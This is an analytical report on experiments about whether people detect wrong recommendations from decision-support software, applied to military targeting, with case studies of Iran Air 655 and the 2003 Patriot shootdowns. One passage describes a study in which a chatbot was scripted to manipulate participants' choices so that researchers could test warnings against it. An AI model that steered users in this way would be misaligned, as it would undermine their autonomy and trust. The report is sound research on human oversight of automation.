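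### Reasons and uncertainty for unmanned vehicles

The best result for disclosure in a military setting comes from Mercado and colleagues (2016), whose work the National Academies committee reviewed. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first- and second-choice plan for each mission. The basic display showed the agent's proposals, a second added its reasoning, and a third added both its reasoning and its uncertainty.

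| Added to the display | Correct use of the agent's advice | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty, on top of reasoning | +2% | +14% |

In Mercado's experiment, correct rejection, which is the same as error detection, improved at both steps. Uncertainty information barely increased the acceptance of good advice, so nearly all of its benefit came from mistakes that people caught. In the drone intrusion experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, richer interfaces mostly led people to accept more correct verdicts. Participants' trust also rose with each step in Mercado's experiment, so a questionnaire alone would have made the two experiments look alike, although error detection improved in one and stayed flat or fell in the other.

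Two features of the task may explain the difference. Participants knew the aims of each mission, so they could check the agent's reasons against those aims, much as people could see whether a path in a maze crossed a wall. They also had a second plan on the screen, which they could choose if they rejected the first. An operator who rejects a target recommendation still doesn't know what the building is used for, and may have to explain the decision to a commander. The result probably applies better to software that recommends routes or weapons than to software that decides who belongs to an armed group.

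Other findings in the committee's review are less consistent. The committee found that studies of transparency differ widely in what they display, so it is unclear which information is most valuable in real time. Stowers and colleagues (2017) found that showing the system's uncertainty improved performance, but some studies found no matching rise in trust, which need not be a bad thing. Several experiments found that fuller displays did not increase workload, while Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that uncertainty information did. In a 1990 study by Selcon, people took longer to decide when the system's confidence was high, even though a confidence figure should make decisions easier. Endsley and Kiris (1994) found that the way confidence was shown significantly affected decision time. A rule that only requires systems to display uncertainty would leave designers to decide what to show and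 how to show it.

Telling people about their own trust appears to be less useful than telling them about the system. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback meant to correct participants' trust did not make their use of a decision aid more accurate, but greater transparency helped. Research on robots has been less favorable to transparency, as the headline of the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* suggests. In the article, Army Research Laboratory researcher Wright says that the usefulness of such information seems to depend on context, and that researchers need to learn which tasks require a deeper understanding of the machine's reasoning.

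*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews a research programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded until 2021. It reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and that they were more helpful when the AI was wrong. The last finding would matter a great deal for error detection, but the teams used different tasks and measures, and most of the tasks were civilian, so it is not a general result about operators or about targeting.

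### Nine thousand people and a coin toss

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part or all of a feature hidden. After each answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member and could keep their answer or switch.

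The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this team member either as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or as still undergoing both. They call these descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but the descriptions concern the team member's preparation, not the aircraft on the screen, whereas a confidence score such as 62 percent usually refers to a single case. Participants received no reasons for the team member's recommendations.

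The researchers also randomized whether the advice was right, so the adviser was right about half the time however they described it. With only two possible answers, that is no better than chance. This design is good for finding out what makes people switch, but it cannot show whether people rely on a good system to the right degree, because the study didn't include one.

Participants switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. A random adviser contradicts a person's first answer half the time, so if hardly anybody switched after the adviser agreed with them, people switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Describing an AI adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by only 1.7 percentage points after adjustment for other factors. The effect was substantial among people whose general trust in AI was above average and much smaller among the others. A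 statement about testing may thus have the most influence on operators who already trust AI more than most and least need encouragement to rely on it.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a middling level of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, combined into one index, were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same pattern held inside an army, a short introductory course on AI might make some sceptical officers rely on AI too much.

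The worry is reasonable, but the study is weak evidence for it. It compared different people and did not train anyone. The average participant scored 0.23 on an index with a maximum of 1, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both knowledge questions entirely correctly, so the top of the curve is based on very few people. The switching rate also doesn't show whether a person who switched 16 percent of the time did so on the right occasions.

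A further analysis looked only at switches that changed whether an answer was right, and measured the share that went from wrong to right. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share was around 50 percent for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Those with the least background were following bad advice about as often as good advice.

The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, with no time pressure, when guessing would have given 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that there is no reason to expect people who make such identifications for a living to differ. But following a coin toss would make a trained analyst less accurate, which is not true of someone who is already guessing.

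*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants decided whether the figures they had seen were enemies or civilian allies, then received random feedback from a robot. Following the feedback reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent in both experiments. Participants were less confident in their initially wrong answers and more willing to change them, which slightly limited the loss.

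Participants in the experiments were also less inclined to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than one of an enemy. The study suggests that people might be less susceptible to unreliable advice to harm than to unreliable advice to refrain from harm. For false positives, this is one of the more hopeful results in the literature. However, the participants had already decided that the figure was a civilian before the robot disagreed. An operator who opens a queue of target recommendations usually sees the flag first, and may never form an initial judgment that could counter it.

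### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They report that cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group, and that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time.

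The 3.9 and 9.0 percent rates cover only the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice by looking. The denominator is all the remaining trials, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. The cadet figure is close to the 524 or so trials expected from 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four ninths of them. Because the denominator includes trials with correct advice, the rates understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. A regression limited to trials with wrong advice puts the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

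| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

A bigger problem with the figure of about 45 percent is that it seems to count cadets who were already right as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count a person as following advice only if that person switched to it, and someone who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed did not switch. The AI's advice was correct in roughly half of the trials, so 44.4 percent of all trials would be nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. Cadets are unlikely to have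 rejected correct advice that often, so most of those 229 cases were probably cadets who already had the right answer.

The study therefore does not establish that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms. It also cannot support Kahn and colleagues' finding that aversion is far more common than automation bias in both groups, because most people usually keep their first answer. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer, but agreement with the advice is a simpler reason than either.

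The same way of counting makes the other figure look better than it should. If a cadet mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and the AI adviser made the same mistake, the cadet had no reason to switch. That case does not count as automation bias, and blaming the AI for it would be unfair. But the cadet still missed a wrong recommendation, so the case counts as a failure of error detection.

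If first answers in the test were right as often as in practice, and people who agreed with wrong advice kept their answers, cadets would have ended up with the wrong answer in roughly 23 + 8 = 31 percent of the trials with wrong advice, and the public in 48 + 18 = 66 percent. Cadets would then have caught 69 percent of the errors and the public 34 percent. Of the 35-point difference, 25 points come from the first answer and only 10 from resisting the advice. Time pressure probably made first answers worse than in practice, so both detection rates are likely too high, but the split is still informative. On this rough estimate, the cadets caught more errors mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft.

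That fits what Wood would expect and is some evidence that the proficiency tests in section 1647 of the Senate defence bill would help operators catch errors.

After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, the cadets' odds of switching to wrong advice were still about 0.39 times those of the public, with a wide uncertainty range of about 0.19 to 0.81. None of the other factors predicted who would switch, including AI background, which had shaped the curve in the larger survey.

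Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI are the likely reason for the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. There are other possible explanations. The cadets volunteered for a small course credit after the director of their class asked them to take part. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes widely familiar. The public also came from nine countries, while all the cadets attended one American academy. Comparing cadets in their first and last years would give better evidence of the education's effect.

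The questionnaire results again show that trust is a poor guide to behavior. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, cadets trusted AI slightly more than the public did (0.61 against 0.59), yet they followed its wrong advice less than half as often. On the individual statement that AI is more accurate than humans, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points among the public, while those who disagreed led by 6.9 points among cadets. Cadets were also more likely to see many beneficial applications for AI and more likely to call it dangerous. An armed force that reported only the combined score would have missed what is probably the most important difference.

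### What a line about testing did

The cadets also differed from the comparison group in how they responded to the adviser's testing status. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Among the young, university-educated members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI hardly mattered to the cadets. The cadets' percentages do not fit the study's summary table, in which they switched in 14 percent of the trials that allowed it, so the ratio between the two conditions is safer to use than the percentages themselves.

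Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of "justified confidence", which West Point tries to teach and which means that trust in a system matches its real accuracy. Trusting tested systems more is a good habit, because they are usually better than untested ones.

In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested. The description was in effect false, yet the trained group accepted almost twice as much advice in response to it. The cadets could not discover that it was false because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. The result supports requiring honest information about testing, since officers will probably use it, but they will also use dishonest or outdated information in the same way. The Air Force program that failed on data from a new sensor would have seemed well tested to anyone who relied on its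 earlier results.

"Under these conditions" was the most important phrase in the description the cadets read, and also the one they could least verify.

### What officers say they would trust

Surveys of serving officers are a different kind of evidence. *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (Lushenko, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in which members of the American military judged descriptions of invented systems. The systems' features varied at random, so the researcher could work out which ones changed people's judgement. Lushenko and Sparrow had surveyed cadets the year before. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as finding that the military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a conservative view of its appropriate use and oversight.

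These findings help show which safeguards officers would welcome. They cannot show whether an officer would catch a mistake, because respondents judged descriptions of systems and did not see any wrong recommendations. An officer who sincerely favours strict human oversight may still approve a recommendation without much thought after reviewing dozens of others in the same shift.

*Black Box Warfare*, the Israeli study mentioned earlier, tested explanations on military personnel, but its reported finding about algorithm aversion concerns only whether they accepted advice.

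### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have given trained targeting personnel the same target recommendations with and without reasons, calibrated confidence scores and contrary evidence, and counted how many wrong ones they rejected. Separate studies have covered parts of this design. Mercado and colleagues tested reasons and uncertainty and measured correct rejections, but of vehicle plans rather than targets. Kahn and colleagues tested future officers on a military identification task, but without explanations or real confidence scores. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told participants the true reliability of the system as a whole, but not of each identification.

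The tasks also leave out the hardest kind of target, a person who may or may not belong to an armed group. The aircraft experiments contained no civilians, so participants could not make the false positive that matters most in the law of war, mistaking a civilian for a target. The study with civilian allies included civilians, but participants only had to recognise figures and had no record of calls or visits to weigh.

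These experiments, like the civilian ones, rarely let people gather more evidence before deciding. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes one of the few that do. Participants looked for troop movements in satellite data with a simulated system that was right 67 or 84 percent of the time. They could accept its classification or open a review that showed three pieces of the data and the system's stated confidence. The study aimed to model trust, but the same design could be used to measure whether people open the review for the right cases. The military experiments also leave out the second officer or lawyer who may look at a case afterwards, and people who expect a later check may examine a flag less carefully.

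Realistic software for such tests also exists. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a simulated battle on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a digital map for military users. The researchers marked uncertainty about the identity of software-recognised targets with either a label or a dot that shows more information when the user points at it. The scenario pauses at decision points so they can assess the users.

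The main obstacle is probably the number of wrong recommendations an experiment needs. Suppose a bare flag leads to error detection of 70 percent and researchers want to know whether a better display raises it to 80 percent. By the usual standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect), each group must review about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.8\times0.2)}{(0.8-0.7)^2}\approx 290$$

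wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and each officer reviews 50, that takes 58 officers per group. Four groups (a bare flag, reasons, a confidence score and contrary evidence) would need 232, almost exactly the number of cadets who took part at West Point. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because decisions by the same person resemble each other.

If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, as a supplier might promise, each group needs 580 officers or much longer sessions. Researchers can save effort by planting more errors than operators would meet in the field, but people who see many errors become more alert, so the experiment would overstate how many they catch when errors are rare. An armed force could avoid this by planting occasional known errors among the routine recommendations in its exercises. It would collect the 290 cases over months, from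 the people who do the work, at an error rate they are used to.

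## Experiments on contrary evidence and independent judgement

Researchers have tested contrary evidence, the third addition to a bare flag, on civilian tasks. They have often also tested making people think before they see the software's answer. Both ideas respond to the worry that someone who reads "command post" first may spend the remaining time looking for reasons to agree.

### Judging before seeing the answer

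Doctors call measures that interrupt a quick judgement as it is being made, such as a checklist or a pause, "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to software advice. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. Simulated software identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

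Some participants worked without the software. Others saw the advice and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the software was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to an answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change it.

| | No software | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
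|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the software was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the software when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of cases that people got right when the software was wrong. But people who had never seen the wrong advice did far better still, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to that advice.

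Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse on the meals that the software got right. With a quarter of the advice wrong, the formula $A = p\,h + (1-p)\,d$ implies that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 percent. If the same changes held for 100 target recommendations, 10 of them wrong, operators would catch about two more errors and reject four or five more correct recommendations. That may be an excellent trade for a planned strike, where rejecting a recommendation can mean another drone flight, but it would be a bad one for a ship's crew facing a missile.

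When the software was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The waiting design would add 50 minutes to a hundred recommendations, and Buçinca and colleagues give no timings for the others. The gains went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thinking, and these were also the people who liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

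*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such friction more readily. They may, but it might not help them. In a randomised trial that PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) summarises, a debiasing exercise did not improve physicians' diagnoses, although the physicians believed that it worked. Experts who judge first may also stick to their own answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged first used the software's advice less, even though it was more accurate than they were.

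Newer experiments have not settled the matter. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them at certain points. Without any help, participants followed its steering 71.7 percent of the time. A warning that they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7 percent. When they had to type a reply to the same warning before continuing, the figure was 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning. With 30 people in each group, the two kinds of warning may be equally effective, but there is no sign that requiring a reply helped. The reply had no minimum length, so people could type anything to get past the warning.

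*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which were meant to make people work out the rest. In two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Full explanations are probably easy to check in these tasks, as in the mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used.

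Committing to a judgement first is also weak protection against a persuasive argument. In the drone intrusion experiment, everyone who used the chat assistant had committed first, but they still gave up most of their correct judgements when the software disagreed.

### Evidence for and against each possibility

The computer scientist Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to the recommendation itself. He describes two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always states an opinion and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI".

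In Miller's example, a clinician examines a skin lesion that could have any of seven diagnoses. The software narrows these to three likely ones without choosing among them. The clinician selects basal cell carcinoma and sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The clinician can then check the other two diagnoses in the same way.

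Part of the case for evaluative AI comes from a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best jumped to a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it. Miller accepts that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes effort. Evaluative AI is meant for infrequent, consequential decisions made by someone with time to explore. A planned strike on a headquarters fits those conditions much better than a queue of a hundred flags a day.

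Intelligence analysts have long had a manual version of this. In analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, the analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them does not help the analyst choose between them, however alarming it looks. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the most evidence for it.

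Tests of the method have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave a probability task to analysts who had just learned the method and to colleagues who used no set method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their colleagues were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied how 50 analysts worked through such a task and found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The researchers also found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and signs that it may increase inconsistency and error.

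Software could at least fill in the table without skipping steps. Le and colleagues did this with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $T$ and a piece of evidence $x$, it is

$$w(x)=\ln\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(x\mid \text{not }T)}.$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the earlier example of the office building with a clinic on its ground floor, suppose that one in four buildings of this type is a command post, so the odds start at 1 to 3. Compared with other buildings of this type, command posts have such vehicle movements four times as often (weight +1.39), such intercepted calls six times as often (+1.79), and reports of a clinic one fifth as often (−1.61). The weights add up to +1.57, which multiplies the odds by 4.8 and gives a probability of 62 percent. Without the clinic report, the probability would be 89 percent. A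 screen that showed all three weights would let the operator see the clinic report even if 62 percent were enough to flag the building.

Le and colleagues tested such a display with 302 people, who classed houses as low, medium or high in price. The model misclassified half of the 12 houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price level, without the prediction.

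| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose another answer when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People who saw evidence on all three prices also had slightly better Brier scores than those who saw the prediction (0.27 against 0.29, where lower is better) and took no longer. But if the software were wrong one time in ten, the same changes would mean about two more errors caught and six more correct recommendations rejected in every hundred, a trade-off similar to that for cognitive forcing. Le and colleagues' design favoured the display because the software was wrong half the time, which made caution more useful.

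The display also failed badly for one house. All the evidence favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people demand before they say yes. They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell real cases from false ones, called sensitivity, from the threshold for accepting a case, called the criterion:

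$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[Z(H)+Z(F)].$$

$H$ is the share of real cases a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $Z$ converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. Sensitivity $d'$ differs from error detection $d$. An analyst who accepts 80 percent of real targets and 20 percent of false ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a criterion of 0. An analyst who accepts 90 percent of real targets and 34 percent of false ones has the same sensitivity but a criterion of −0.44. The second analyst is just as skilled but approves 14 more of every 100 false targets.

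In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from software that was right 70 percent of the time. A bare recommendation lowered people's criterion, their threshold for judging a theme present, by 0.19 relative to people working without software. A recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation, their criterion was still 0.21 lower. Among those with software, only people who explored the evidence without any recommendation kept a criterion close to that of people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but this knowledge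 did not prevent the shift in their criterion.

This partly contradicts Le and colleagues, who found that decisions improved and took no extra time. The puzzles may have needed more exploration than the house prices. The more useful result for targeting is that contrary evidence shown beside a flag may not cancel the flag's influence. If that holds for officers, a rule that adds contrary evidence but leaves the flag at the top of the screen would lose part of the benefit.

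### Software that disagrees

Contrary evidence can also come from a second model. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) reports an experiment in which 178 people judged which of 20 hotel reviews were fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Some saw only the model's prediction, some also saw the words that supported it, and some saw words for and against it from the same model. The rest saw the supporting words, then a second model's opposing prediction and the words that supported it.

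The disagreeing model significantly reduced how often people followed wrong predictions, without significantly lowering overall accuracy. People who saw evidence for and against from a single model followed wrong predictions significantly more often than those who saw two models disagree. This may be because people take a few words in another colour as a minor reservation, but a second model's opposite answer as a dispute.

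Reingold and colleagues had to choose reviews on which the two models disagreed, which were only 10 percent of the test reviews. They also trained models to disagree, and the best of these corrected only about 40 percent of the first model's mistakes. On the other 60 percent, both models would have given the same wrong answer, so the operator would have seen no dissent. Retraining a model until its answer flipped produced a dissent for about 80 percent of the test reviews. But if every flag comes with a dissent, its presence doesn't help the operator identify which flags are wrong.

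A devil's advocate has the same weakness, because it must object even when there is no good objection. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared this role with ordinary recommendations and found that it consistently reduced reliance on wrong advice but also increased the rejection of right advice. When groups used a devil's advocate in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said it helped not to be the only one with a different opinion, which could matter to a young analyst who disagrees with a colonel. Another thought it was better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same either way.

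*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant, built on a small language model, that gave reasons against its own answer when the user's trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. High-trust users followed wrong advice 42.4 percent of the time instead of 56.4, and low-trust users rejected right advice 44.4 percent of the time instead of 65.1. Each condition had only 30 people. An armed force using this method would have to keep measuring its operators' trust, and would be giving its most sceptical officers extra reasons to approve a strike.

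In an AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong, left accuracy about the same (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

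The improvement is real, but 57.6 percent is not much better than chance, and the nine-point gap between the two groups afterwards is small for groups of roughly a hundred. Small-group discussion after the debate added nothing. Most of the language models that replaced the human judge did not benefit as much, and some did worse after a debate, so replacing the officer with a cheap model would be risky.

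A lone objector can even make people's judgements less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), when a single adviser argued against people's first opinions on claims about COVID-19, their accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. A devil's advocate arguing against a correct flag would be in the same position as that adviser.

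Carro and colleagues note that in earlier work debate consistently beat simply answering the question only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Targeting often meets this condition because an operator rarely has time to read the whole file, but the operator would then have to take the debaters' quotations on trust.

### Several answers instead of one

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* used a preregistered randomised trial to test the lists of possible labels that conformal prediction produces. People were more accurate with lists that grew when the software was uncertain than with fixed-length lists that had the same guaranteed probability of containing the correct label. This supports using the length of the list to show uncertainty, but it does not show that a list is better than one label with a good confidence score.

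*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has worked out how a person should best use such a set. If the list for a vehicle reads "launcher, lorry", the operator knows that both are possible but not whether the odds are even or twenty to one. Some operators will treat any list containing "launcher" as confirmation, and others will reject any containing "lorry". An armed force that used answer sets would need a rule for what operators do next, such as ordering a new image whenever a list contains both a military and a civilian label.

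### Why contrary evidence is hard to produce

A system that scores buildings as command posts looks for signs of command posts. It can find a clinic only if it also searches medical registers, aid agencies' lists or local news, which someone must first have connected to it. The message "no contrary evidence" could mean that a thorough search found nothing or that no search took place, so the screen should list the sources the system searched and how recent they are.

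Evidence for and against a flag may also share a fault. Old imagery, for example, makes both the reasons to strike and the reasons not to strike out of date. The weights in the office building example also assume that the vehicle movements and the calls are independent. If the callers were talking about those same vehicles, the calls add almost no evidence, and the probability drops from 62 to about 21 percent. The operator could not tell this from the three weights on the screen.

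Contrary evidence can also be shown too often. Almost every real target has something odd about it, so if the screen shows the strongest objection to each flag, ninety of a hundred objections may be to correct flags. Operators could respond by rejecting more correct flags, as people did with the devil's advocate, or by learning to ignore the objections. Some false alarms are tolerable. In *AI Watchdog*, roughly a third of the warnings appeared at points where the researchers had scripted no manipulation, and the dismissable warning still worked. But that session lasted less than an hour, and an analyst may see such warnings for months. A sensible limit would be to display an objection prominently only if it lowers the probability by more than some tested amount, and to leave the rest one click away.

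### The office building, with and without the report

The table applies each design to the office building, which has a clinic on the ground floor in both cases. In the middle column, the database contains the report about the clinic, and in the last column, nobody has filed one.

| Design | Clinic report in the database | No clinic report |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first, then see the flag | Operator finds the clinic only by opening that report unprompted | Operator might know the street |
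| Evaluative AI | "Clinic on ground floor" counts against "command post" | Evidence supports "command post", at 89 percent |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Analyst has to enter the report and list "clinic" and "both" as hypotheses | Analyst may notice that nothing rules out civilian use |
| Second model | Dissents if it gives the report more weight | Probably agrees with the first |
| Devil's advocate or debate | Quotes the report | Objects to the age of the imagery, as it might for any old image |
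| Answer set | "Command post, clinic", if "clinic" is among its labels | "Command post" |
| Independent verification | New drone footage shows patients at the door | The same |

The building could be both a command post and a clinic, so the display has to include "both" as an option.

### Checking with a source the system did not use

Independent verification is the only design in the table that gives the same result in both columns, because it doesn't depend on what the software has stored or how it describes its own reasoning. This is the argument for the non-AI check in the Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill.

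An outside check can catch many more errors than a second model. If 10 of 100 flags are wrong and a second model corrects 40 percent of the first one's mistakes, as in the hotel reviews, six wrong flags pass undisputed. An outside check that recognises nine in ten wrong flags and wrongly disputes one in ten right ones would let one wrong flag through and leave nine right ones needing another look. The outside check's rates are invented, and none of the experiments above let people consult a source that the software lacked. An outside check may also lack independence, for example if the drone crew is ordered to "confirm command post" and reports any parked vehicle as confirmation.

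It would be better to ask the crew what the building is used for without mentioning the flag. The meal experiment gives some support for this, since people who never saw the wrong advice did best on the meals the software got wrong.

Outside checks take flying hours and staff, so a force with a hundred flags a day may be able to check only twenty. Contrary evidence could help it choose which ones, and the office building at 62 percent would be an obvious candidate. But the database may contain no evidence against the worst errors, as in the last column of the table, so the force should pick some of the twenty at random from the flags that look certain.

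## Records of use in war

Wartime records cannot be used to calculate how often operators detect wrong recommendations, because people learn which recommendations were wrong only afterwards, usually from an investigation into a death. In an experiment, researchers decide this beforehand. Wartime records do sometimes show what information operators had when they made a mistake, what they lacked, and whether the missing information might have changed the decision.

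### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues count this as a case of algorithm aversion because they believe the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the plane correctly.

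The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. The ship's data tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code, so the system's data were right. But Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter. It supplied position, speed, altitude and transponder replies, and people decided what the aircraft was. The crew had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator then reported a military transponder reply, probably because the equipment was still set to the area around the airfield and picked up another aircraft there. After that, crew members called out a descending F-14 although their consoles showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty's team blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which the crew unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected.

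The crew misread or misreported correct data, but they did not reject a correct recommendation, because the system never made one. Fogarty concluded in his report that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The large screens showed a symbol for the aircraft without its altitude. Small consoles showed the altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember the previous reading. After reviewing the case, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended better displays, including altitude on the large screens.

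The word "climbing" on the screen would have given the captain making the decision evidence against the reports he was hearing. It might well have changed his decision, because the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and a captain who had just heard several people say "descending" might have believed them over the screen. An explanation or a confidence score would not have helped, because Aegis had no classification to explain.

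### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, classifies the objects it detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing all three people on board.

According to the British board of inquiry, the crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They saw a symbol for an incoming missile and no friendly reply to the system's electronic challenge. They did not see that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were broad enough to cover weapons from all over the world, most of which Iraq did not have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily ask other units what those units saw. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably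 have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

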